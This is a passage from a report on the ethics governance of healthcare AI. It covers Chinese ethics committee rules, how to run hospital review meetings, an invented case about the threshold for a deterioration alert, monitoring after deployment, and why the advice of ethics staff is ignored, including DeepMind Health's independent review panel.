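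Staff should also take part in these discussions. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at three large US health systems, Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic, now influence AI investments and tool design. Organisations should choose staff members by asking who will have to act when the system produces a result. For the operating-room scheduling system, that would have meant including the clerks.

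### China's rules on ethics committees

China has made ethics committees a legal duty for many organisations that work on AI. On 3 April 2026 the government announced trial measures from ten departments. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline, but the unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reads more like a set of obligations. The measures cover universities, research institutes, companies and medical institutions whose AI research or development may pose ethical risks.

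The measures do not appear to require every organisation to have its own committee. They refer back to China's general ethics review rules of 2023, which require one only where an organisation's research touches on ethically sensitive areas and let other organisations choose. Geopolitechs' commentary, however, suggests that every organisation needs one. An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, must use an outside review centre. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which likewise says that organisations may "set up or outsource" the committee.

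The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a full review, including someone from each of those fields. The committee may invite outside advisers who have no stake in the project, but they can't vote. It normally has 30 days to approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and must give reasons for a refusal. The applicant then has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

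Two committee members can review a low-risk project on their own. If either has doubts or they disagree, the project goes to the full committee. Some higher-risk projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health, also need a second review by government-organised experts.

After approving a project, a Chinese committee must normally review it again within 12 months, or within six if it is on the higher-risk list, and can suspend or stop the work. The Munich group deliberately withheld that power from embedded ethicists. *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (刘, 2026) reports that, under an August 2026 guideline on AI in medical imaging, ethics reviewers should also watch for drift after a model goes into use. However, the measures don't mention patients as committee members, and the committee belongs to the organisation whose projects it judges.

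It is too early to know how well the rules work. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the government would first test them in provinces with national AI pilot zones. The main difficulty may be competence. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics"), that committees vary widely in their ability to review research and should hire independent advisers when they lack an expert. Liu also warned against simply accepting another hospital's approval, because a project that is safe at a leading hospital may be dangerous at one with less experience.

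### Running the meetings

Frameworks for evaluating health AI often lack practical guidance, as Wells, Nguyen and McWilliams (2025) point out in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. The examples above are detailed enough to suggest how a hospital might run its own discussions.

A group of seven to nine is large enough to cover the main kinds of knowledge and small enough for everyone to speak. It needs an ethicist, a developer or data scientist, a doctor and a nurse who would use the tool, a manager who controls the budget, and at least two patients, because one patient among professionals may find it hard to object. A lawyer should attend when the law is uncertain. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) distinguishes law, which sets the minimum everyone must respect, from ethics, which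 concerns whether one should do something the law allows. A lawyer's approval therefore doesn't settle the ethical question. When the hospital is buying a finished product, someone from the company should answer questions and leave before the group decides.

Meeting once a month is reasonable and matches how often Stanford's leaders meet. Certain events should put a project on the agenda automatically: choosing what the model will predict, choosing the data, approving a release, and changing the purpose or the alert threshold. Hospital patients and anyone who works with the system should also be able to request a discussion, and the project's leader shouldn't be able to block the request. ASBH's rule for clinical ethics consultation works the same way.

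The ethicist and a developer can prepare the case together using the VHA's five steps. Clarifying the request matters most, because "Is this tool ethical?" is too broad to answer in a meeting. People can settle a more specific one in an hour, such as "Should we switch on this alert in March, knowing that it misses more patients in one group?" Members should receive two pages in plain language a week ahead, with the main results for each group of patients and a list of what nobody knows yet.

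Someone with no stake in the project should run the meeting. That person probably shouldn't be the ethicist, who can't easily argue for a position while making sure everyone else gets a fair hearing. A useful habit from moral case deliberation is to have everyone state a view before the discussion starts. The most senior doctor should go last.

When people disagree, the facilitator should find out whether they disagree about facts or about values. If a nurse and a developer expect different numbers of false alarms, they can run a test. If they agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the alarms are worth it, more data won't help, and somebody has to decide. The group should know before it meets whether it votes, advises a named person or needs everyone's consent. Requiring consent gives each member a veto, which is too much for routine decisions. For most hospitals, the simplest arrangement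 is probably for the group to advise a named executive, who must answer it in writing. Two members can review small projects, as in China, and refer them to the full group if they disagree.

The record needs to include the decision, the reasons for it, the options the group rejected, any dissent, and who must do what by when. It should also include what would make the group reopen the decision. Minutes that list only who attended and what they approved are of little use to someone who has to work out, a year later, why the group chose a particular threshold.

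### An invented example: an alert for deteriorating patients

In this fictional example, with invented numbers, a hospital plans to use software that warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to deteriorate. It has tested the software on the records of 10,000 admissions, about a year's worth, in which 200 patients deteriorated. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 160 of them and misses 40. Its specificity is 90%, so it raises false alarms for 10% of the 9,800 patients who did not deteriorate, or 980 patients. Only 14% of the 1,140 alerts are correct, because so few patients deteriorate.

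The data scientist then separates out the 2,000 admissions of patients who needed an interpreter. The alert caught 24 of the 40 who deteriorated, or 60%, compared with 136 of 160, or 85%, among everyone else. Patients who needed an interpreter were a fifth of those who deteriorated but two-fifths of those the alert missed.

At the meeting, a nurse offers an explanation. The software relies partly on nurses' notes about pain, confusion and breathlessness, and those notes are short at night, when interpreters are hard to find. The nurse adds that three alerts a day across the hospital are manageable, but six would overwhelm the one emergency team on duty at night. A doctor points out that an alert helps only if it comes before staff would have noticed the problem themselves, and that the test didn't measure this.

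The data scientist warns that with only 40 patients in the smaller group, the true figure for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, although the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. A patient who has relied on an interpreter would rather be woken by a false alarm than have staff miss a real one.

The ethicist asks whether the alert would leave the smaller group worse off than it is now, or only help it less. It could leave the group worse off if nurses took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was well. The ethicist also asks what equal treatment means here, since using the same threshold for everyone gives the two groups unequal chances of a warning.

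The group considers lowering the threshold so that the alert responds to smaller signs of trouble. The data scientist has estimated the results over one year.

| Option | Caught in the larger group (of 160) | Caught in the smaller group (of 40) | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one threshold as it is | 136 | 24 | 980 | 14% |
| Lower it for everyone | 148 | 30 | 1,960 | 8% |
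| Lower it only for the smaller group | 136 | 30 | 1,176 | 12% |
| Delay the alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Lowering the threshold for everyone catches the most patients but raises the number of alerts to almost six a day. A three-month delay would avoid false alarms, but about 50 patients would deteriorate in that time, and the alert would have caught 40 of them. Only about ten of the 50 would need an interpreter, too few to make the estimate for that group much more certain.

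The manager objects to separate thresholds because two patients with the same score would get different treatment. The data scientist replies that the same score doesn't mean the same risk. Among the extra patients a lower threshold would flag, about 3% of those who need an interpreter would deteriorate, compared with 1.5% of the others. Catching one more patient would mean about 33 false alarms among those who need an interpreter and 65 among the others. The lawyer thinks the hospital can defend separate thresholds if it writes down this reasoning and checks the local law on discrimination first.

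The doctor still prefers a lower threshold for everyone, since it would catch 12 more patients. The chief nurse, whom the hospital has named to decide, disagrees and signs this record:

> We will switch on the alert on 1 March, with a lower threshold for patients who need an interpreter, if the legal check finds no obstacle. Before then it will run for two weeks without showing alerts to staff, so that the data team can check that it works on live records. We expect it to catch six more patients a year than a single threshold would, but also to raise 196 more false alarms, about one every two days. We rejected a lower threshold for everyone because the night team could not answer the alerts in time. We rejected a longer delay because it would leave patients without warnings and we would learn little from it. The ward manager will tell staff not to skip a check because the alert has not gone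 off. The operations manager will arrange telephone interpreters at night by 1 March. The doctor dissents because 12 patients a year in the larger group will go without a warning that we could have given them. We will discuss the threshold again on 1 September, or sooner if the night team grows or any ward reports that it has stopped answering the alerts.

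## Reviewing a system after it is in use

The hypothetical hospital set a date to reconsider its decision on the ward alert. Any approval of a medical AI system needs such a date, because a model's performance can change even if nobody touches the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an overview of the field, attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, disease prevalence, and data from other systems. Such a change is called drift when it affects how well a model works.

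Some variation in a system's measured performance is only noise. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period, so someone who checked it only once could have thought it was failing or improving.

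Vendors send out updates, and a tool that one ward has tested can spread to another with different patients. Staff may also use a tool in ways nobody planned. In the *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial *The Ethics of Integration*, Yiadom points out that even software that summarises patients' records accurately can change what clinicians pay attention to or look up for themselves.

AI devices still need checking after a regulator clears them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only three devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

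Algorithmovigilance is the continuing work of watching healthcare algorithms for harmful effects, finding out why they occur and preventing more of them. The word adapts "pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a vendor can change software overnight, while a drug stays the same from year to year. Software can also do harm by failing to give an alert, which is hard to notice because the patient looks like any other patient who got worse.

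### The ward alert six months later

Suppose that the hospital also opened a unit for its frailest patients in March, so patients on ordinary wards are now healthier. At the September review, the data scientist reports that patients on these wards deteriorate in 100 of every 10,000 admissions, half the rate in the original test. The model is unchanged, and at the single threshold the hospital first tested, it would still catch 80% of patients who deteriorate and raise false alarms for 10% of the others.

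| For every 10,000 admissions | Original test | September |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 100 |
| Caught | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 980 | 990 |
| Alerts that are right | 14% | 7.5% |

Nurses would now answer about 13 alerts to find one patient in trouble, up from seven. The 80% and 10% figures would stay the same, so someone who tracked only those would miss the change.

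The group accepted some false alarms in return for a certain number of early warnings. It now gets half as many warnings for the same number of false alarms. Each false alarm takes a nurse away from somebody else and may wake a patient who is well. Deciding how many false alarms are worth one early warning is a moral question that the data scientist has no special authority to answer.

The hospital's actual policy uses a lower threshold for patients who need an interpreter, which makes the question harder. If deterioration has halved in both groups, the alert now catches 83 patients per 10,000 admissions and raises 1,188 false alarms, so 6.5% of alerts are right. Among patients who stay well, one in five of those who need an interpreter gets a false alarm, compared with one in ten of the others. Catching one more patient who needs an interpreter used to add about 33 false alarms and now adds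 about 66. The hospital rejected an option that would have added roughly that many for each extra patient caught in the other group.

The fall in deterioration could also be the result of nurses responding to alerts by treating patients early. If so, some successful warnings will look like false alarms in the records. The group should find out how much of the fall this explains before it retires the alert for poor performance. The group also still has too few cases among patients who need an interpreter to tell whether the alert works as well for them as it did in the test.

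Real alerts can perform worse than this one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

### A review routine

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research into which measurements should trigger action, so a hospital's limits will partly be guesses. It should still write them down before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. A routine for the ward alert might look like this:

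| What to check | Who checks | How often | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, number of alerts, software version | Data team | Daily, by an automatic check | Missing inputs or an unannounced update |
| Share of alerts that are right; patients missed | Data team and a ward doctor | Monthly | Fewer than 10% of alerts are right for two months running |
| The same figures for each group of patients | Data team and ethicist | Every six months, using all the data so far | A gap that the group did not accept at the start |
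| How often staff answer or dismiss alerts, and how long this takes | Ward manager | Monthly | Any ward stops answering |
| Incidents and complaints | Patient safety office | As they arrive | Serious harm in which an alert, or the lack of one, may have played a part |
| Purpose, consent and workload | Ethicist, with nurses and patients | Every six months and before any new use | A reason in the original record no longer holds |

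Reviewers should interpret the figures on dismissed alerts carefully. A high dismissal rate may mean that the alert is poor or that nurses are exercising good judgement, while a very low rate may mean that they have stopped thinking about the alert.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends requiring separate approval for each model update, tests agreed in advance, and a way to return to the old version. A hospital that buys software can do this only if its contract requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available.

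Generative AI needs different checks, because a written summary has no threshold and no simple rate of false alarms. Ko (2026) suggests controlling which version is in use, tracing statements to their source, watching for invented content and having a person verify the output. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that the output could be good on average but still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. Someone should therefore measure both the time staff save by not writing drafts and the time they spend correcting them.

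The hospital also has to decide who can stop the system. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the US nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging it safe to restart.

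Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. Any nurse or doctor should be able to override the ward alert for the patient in front of them, and the senior nurse on duty should be able to suspend it on that ward without asking anyone. Only the chief nurse, who approved the alert, should be able to restart it, after hearing from the group. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when the data it requires are unavailable or its performance falls outside limits set beforehand, which staff can do without debate at the time. Suspension can harm patients too, so the ward needs a substitute, such as more frequent checks by nurses.

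If nobody is named to monitor a system, everyone can assume that somebody else is doing it. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and proposes assigning responsibility for monitoring, investigating incidents, telling patients and putting things right. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that a brief from the American Medical Association gives separate duties to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations.

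### What an ethicist adds to monitoring

Most of this routine is technical or managerial, and tasks such as counting false alarms don't require an ethicist. An ethicist is more useful for noticing when the reasons for approving a system no longer hold, even if its figures look fine.

The system's purpose can change without anyone announcing it. Suppose a manager at the invented hospital finds the alert's risk scores a convenient guide to how many nurses each ward needs, and starts using them to plan shifts. The software and its accuracy haven't changed, but the group that approved it as a warning system never discussed using it to ration staff. Wards whose patients' notes are short would now get low scores and therefore fewer nurses, which would make the notes even shorter.

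Consent can also go out of date. A hospital may have told patients that software helps nurses watch for deterioration, but not that its scores also affect staffing or that a vendor now uses their records to improve its product. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which nearly half of adults did not even know whether AI had been used in their care. Not every change requires new consent, and asking about each one would tire patients without protecting them. Somebody has to judge which changes a reasonable patient would want to hear about, and clinical ethicists have long experience with that kind of question.

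The workload an AI system creates is an ethical issue as well as a management one, because it can affect patients. If the night team answers every alert by cutting short its conversations with other patients, those patients get less of the staff's time, and no measure of the model's accuracy will show it. Yiadom wants organisations to monitor how AI changes clinical work, and to ask whether users can review its output meaningfully and feel able to overrule it. This is an argument from an editorial, not a tested method. A good ward manager could ask the same questions, but the main advantage of giving the job to an ethicist is that the ethicist isn't also responsible for making the system work.

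To review a system in use, the ethicist needs to read incident reports, complaints and any shared record of ethics consultations, like the one in the IntegratedEthics programme, and to talk to staff on the night shift. A dashboard can't replace these sources. Reports from other hospitals would help too. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes a network through which healthcare providers can now report risks from AI. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and in November 2026 it was still looking for hospitals to take part.

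### How often hospitals check

The newest national figures on local checks in the United States come from a 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Check | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 |
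|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after release | 79% | 58% | Not asked |

Some later work makes these figures sound worse than they are. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored any of their models, but 58.1% is the share that monitored all or most of them.

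Hospitals that are thorough about one check tend to be thorough about the others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the same survey, found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of them, while 32.6% did none of the checks that widely. Thorough hospitals weren't always the first to adopt new tools, since 40% of those that did all three checks on most or all models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one.

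These are hospitals' own accounts. About half of those invited responded, usually through one person who knew the hospital's IT, and the survey didn't establish how good the checks were. A hospital that looks at a vendor's report once a year could truthfully say that it monitors the model. Three-quarters of hospitals also said that more than one body was accountable for evaluation, most often a special AI committee or the heads of departments. Chang and colleagues don't list ethicists among these bodies, though some ethicists may sit on the committees.

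Even less is known about generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records vendor. The paper gives no figures on whether hospitals check these tools.

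*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when software goes live is too strong, since 12 studies are few and a project may have had oversight it didn't report. The review doesn't contradict the national survey, because a data team can monitor a model every week while the nurses who use it have no regular way to report what they see.

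### What rules and guidance require

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 frameworks for governing health AI emphasise monitoring. Laws requiring hospitals to do it are less common.

The most relevant US guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they advised hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, check tools for bias, monitor their quality in use, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. They also advised telling patients about AI that directly affects their care. The guidance is voluntary and lets each hospital decide how closely to monitor a tool, though hospitals should monitor it more closely if it influences treatment. Certification may put more pressure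 on hospitals. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) includes the Joint Commission's certification rules in an analysis of how hospitals are adapting to AI.

The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. A hospital using such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

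These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest. Systems already on sale by the starting date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so some of the oldest models may get the least scrutiny under the Act. Separate EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

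Neither the American guidance nor the EU Act requires an ethicist. A hospital could meet the Act's requirement for competent oversight with a well-trained radiologist. China's trial measures come closest, because the committees that carry out the repeat reviews must include an ethics expert. Elsewhere, a hospital that wants an ethicist at its reviews will have to require one in its own policy.

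## Why ethics advice is ignored and how to tell

A hospital can require an ethicist at every review and still ignore the advice. People who do this work say they lose influence when their advice comes too late, they have no authority, deadlines and rewards favour speed, or the work turns into paperwork. Sometimes the organisation wanted an ethicist only for its reputation. Each problem needs its own remedy. Involving an ethicist earlier, for example, does little good if a product manager can overrule them without giving a reason.

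### Late advice and missing authority

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people, mostly engineers or product managers, who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. Five of the companies mainly served other businesses and three ran social media platforms, so the findings apply to healthcare only by analogy.

The ethics teams had no set way into product work. Product teams often didn't have to deal with them, so ethics staff spent much of their time making friends to find out what their colleagues were building. The teams that let them in tended to be those already interested in fairness. One participant said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so the participant no longer spent much time on remedies that required a lot of work, such as collecting new data, and concentrated on what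 a team could still do before release. Such an adviser may suggest a warning label for a system that needs better data, and the records will show that the team took the advice.

Early access doesn't help much without authority. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist called in before a major launch was told that there were three months left and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The ethics teams generally had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness measure into its company's standard testing platform, but a participant said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Measuring a gap between groups takes a product team almost no work, but closing it may delay the product.

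Many participants accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as supplying good information, and the scientist with the three-month deadline thought product managers were the right people to decide. McLennan and colleagues allow the same division of labour by giving the lead developer the final say.

Some companies gave their review procedures the authority that individuals lacked. At one, ethics staff started by "banging on virtual doors" to persuade teams to take part in a voluntary review. With senior managers' support, the review later became compulsory. Where such reviews were well established, senior managers questioned data that looked cherry-picked, and product teams had to make essential changes before release.

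In healthcare, an ethicist may be too late even at the first meeting if someone has already chosen the technology and is looking for a use for it. For *Integrating ethics in AI development* (2024), Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues interviewed 41 experts on healthcare AI, most of them in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. Thirteen had a background in medicine, twelve in ethics and nine in a technical field. Some of the experts feared that AI was a "shiny new object" that people developed out of a desire to innovate. One medical expert complained that developers ask doctors for problems they can apply AI to, when they should first ask what problems doctors have. Experts also worried that economic incentives compete with the interests of doctors and patients.

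The interviewers asked for opinions about AI in healthcare, partly by describing hypothetical situations, so the study shows what experts worry about but can't show how often a company overrules its ethicist.

### Deadlines, rewards and paperwork

Developers who notice a problem may be no better placed to fix it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Speaking up could damage their careers, and their employers rewarded speed over careful work. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and use "compliance theatre" to describe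 organisations that signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it.

Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers harder won't make the difference. The interviews support her point about working conditions, but they are weaker evidence that engineers already know enough about ethics. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of engineers interviewed, and people who agree to a long interview about ethics probably know more about the subject than their colleagues do. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

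Knowledge of AI ethics appears to vary by role. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, testers, security specialists and researchers. Product managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a system must do, were generally more familiar with AI ethics principles. Testers and security staff knew less, except about privacy and data protection. Managers tended to write guidelines and arrange training, while developers checked outputs and looked for more representative data. Security staff mostly kept to encryption and access control.

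The survey was less global than its number of countries suggests, because nearly half of the participants were in North America and only 16 were in Asia. It also relied on participants' reports of their own knowledge and habits. Even so, the results suggest a plausible way for advice to get lost. A manager who understands a principle may write it into a guideline, but the tester who could check whether the system meets that principle may never have heard of it.

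The two studies are compatible because recognising an unfair decision is different from knowing the principles in published guidelines. Some medical AI developers told Fantus and colleagues that they didn't know what the ethical problems were, and others wanted a bioethicist on the team. A manager can find out which problem is more serious by asking each engineer to name a safeguard they wanted to add and couldn't. Engineers who can't think of one may need training, but if they can name several, the manager should look at deadlines and promotions first.

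Deadlines are hard to change because ethics staff and product teams plan over different periods. In the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, product goals typically covered two weeks to three months. Work that took longer, or that wasn't among the product team's goals, was likely to be postponed repeatedly. Some ethics teams tried to solve this by agreeing on shared targets with product teams. Others persuaded product teams to spread fixes over several releases, which is reasonable for minor faults but leaves early users exposed when a fault is serious.

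### How company priorities absorb ethics work

Ethics staff can also lose influence by succeeding on the company's terms. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd argue this in *Owning Ethics* (2019), drawing on interviews with people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They call these people "ethics owners" and describe three beliefs that shape what ethics owners can do.

One reason companies ignore ethics advice is meritocracy, the belief that the talented people a company has already hired are best able to solve its ethical problems. This leaves little room for people outside the team, such as the Canadian hospital's scheduling clerks. Another is technological solutionism, the belief that a tool or procedure can fix every ethical problem, which leads companies to prefer problems they can measure. The last is market fundamentalism, the belief that a company can afford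 only as much ethics as the market will reward. An ethics owner who accepts this belief has to show that doing the right thing will cost little or bring in money.

All of this can happen in good faith. A technical fix is sometimes the right answer, as it was when the makers of the care-management algorithm changed what it predicted. But a concern that doesn't fit these beliefs may never come up for a decision.

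Ahlawat and colleagues reported something similar five years later. Ethics staff made the most progress when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product fault. Problems that fitted neither description rarely got priority. They call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product a company can release. In a hospital, this approach would probably deal with an alert that misses patients who need interpreters, since that is a fault and perhaps unlawful discrimination. It would do less for a nurse who asks whether the hospital should buy the alert or hire more nurses.

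### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, launched a health division in February 2016 and gave it an unusually independent review panel. The nine unpaid reviewers included a former member of parliament, a venture capitalist and the editor of *The Lancet*. None was a professional ethicist, but the panel and the company published enough to show how outside advisers gain and lose influence.

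The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff about patients with acute kidney injury, which has few early symptoms. Its alerts came from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula, not AI. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind so that it could test the app.

According to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), members had "almost unfettered access", signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press at any time. They chose what to investigate, and their only duty was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to spend without its approval. They spent £59,315, and the company agreed to increase the budget.

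The reviewers read unredacted contracts and hired a law firm, security testers, ergonomics consultants and clinical specialists. The testers found 11 security weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The ergonomics consultants found that clinicians couldn't use the app's screens while wearing surgical gloves. Even with this access, the reviewers didn't seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to patients' records, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

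In that first report, the panel criticised the original data agreement as unclear. It also said that DeepMind had underestimated how hard it is to introduce new technology in hospitals, and had done too little about public fears that Google would get the records. The panel's lawyers advised that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so the panel treated any breach of data protection law in the transfer as a matter for the Royal Free and declined to comment further. Two days before the report came out, the UK's data protection regulator had ruled that the hospital broke the law.

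Outsiders disagreed about the report's value. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should set up similar bodies. The campaign group medConfidential suggested that DeepMind was using the report as an alibi. Shah was right about the panel's freedom, which few company advisers have. But the campaigners also had a point, because the legal advice left open the ethical question of whether a company should accept 1.6 million people's records to test an app, even if the law holds the hospital responsible.

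The panel's work did lead to changes. In its reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health promised to publish all future NHS contracts with few redactions, fix the security weaknesses and pay each reviewer £6,157 a year. In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported several changes to Streams. The app now warned users when it lost its signal, and it offered three choices instead of a yes-or-no button that the panel's experts considered ambiguous. Readers can trace these changes from the consultants' criticism to the product.

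In its second report, the panel asked harder questions about how DeepMind Health would make money and whether Alphabet or a new chief executive could make it break its promises. The reviewers pointed out that the company had said on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google services, although a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. They recommended that the company find ways to make its promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where the law didn't bind it.

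In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He stressed that contracts already restricted its use of patient data, but didn't say how it would protect promises that went beyond the contracts.

The panel had also accepted some limits. Reviewers made the modest concession of giving DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that the company had time to respond. A more important limit was that a DeepMind executive would make the final decision on new reviewers, though the panel's chair would help to nominate them.

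On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that its health division would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the company considered a UK-focused panel "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. A spokesperson quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* said that existing contracts and their restrictions on patient data remained in force.

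The contracts survived the move because hospitals could enforce them, whereas the panel had existed only because DeepMind wanted it. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had promised the reviewers it would. The reviewers had foreseen the problem but had no power to prevent it. Hospitals could have protected the panel by guaranteeing its access and right to publish in their contracts with DeepMind.

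### Closures at Google and Microsoft

Google closed another outside body even faster, cancelling an eight-member council on the ethics of AI and other new technology about a week after announcing it in March 2019. Thousands of employees had objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google has since recruited outside experts for a narrower job. It says the members of its Consumer Health Advisory Panel advise on its health products.

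In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and in 2024 it said more than 400 people were working on responsible AI. An outsider can learn little from that total about whether anyone had taken over the dismissed team's work with designers.

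Ethics staff elsewhere knew the same could happen to them. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said their work could be "wiped out overnight", and several interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer was informally asked to continue some of the work.

### Ethics washing and the replies to it

Critics say that much of this work is ethics washing, done only for show. This is hard to prove because it concerns motives. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited its reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", and according to the panel's reports, DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016. The Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, after *New Scientist* had criticised the Royal Free agreement in April. Even if the dates were certain, they wouldn't show what the company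 wanted from the panel. An outsider will usually learn more by asking which decisions changed.

One reply to the charge is to make rules enforceable. Mittelstadt's evidence on professional codes supports this, as does the finding that ethics staff make more progress when they can point to a law. But enforceable rules can also turn into paperwork. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that privacy officers at technology companies produced extensive documents while the companies kept collecting people's data much as before. The Manchester researchers therefore want regulators to check whether engineers follow the safeguards their company has written down.

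Another response is to publish disagreements. DeepMind Health had to answer its reviewers in public, so anyone could see that it had avoided the question about Alphabet. Publication gave hospitals a reason to ask the question themselves before signing a contract, although it didn't force the company to give a better answer. Ethicists can do this only if they have the right to publish, so their terms of appointment should include it.

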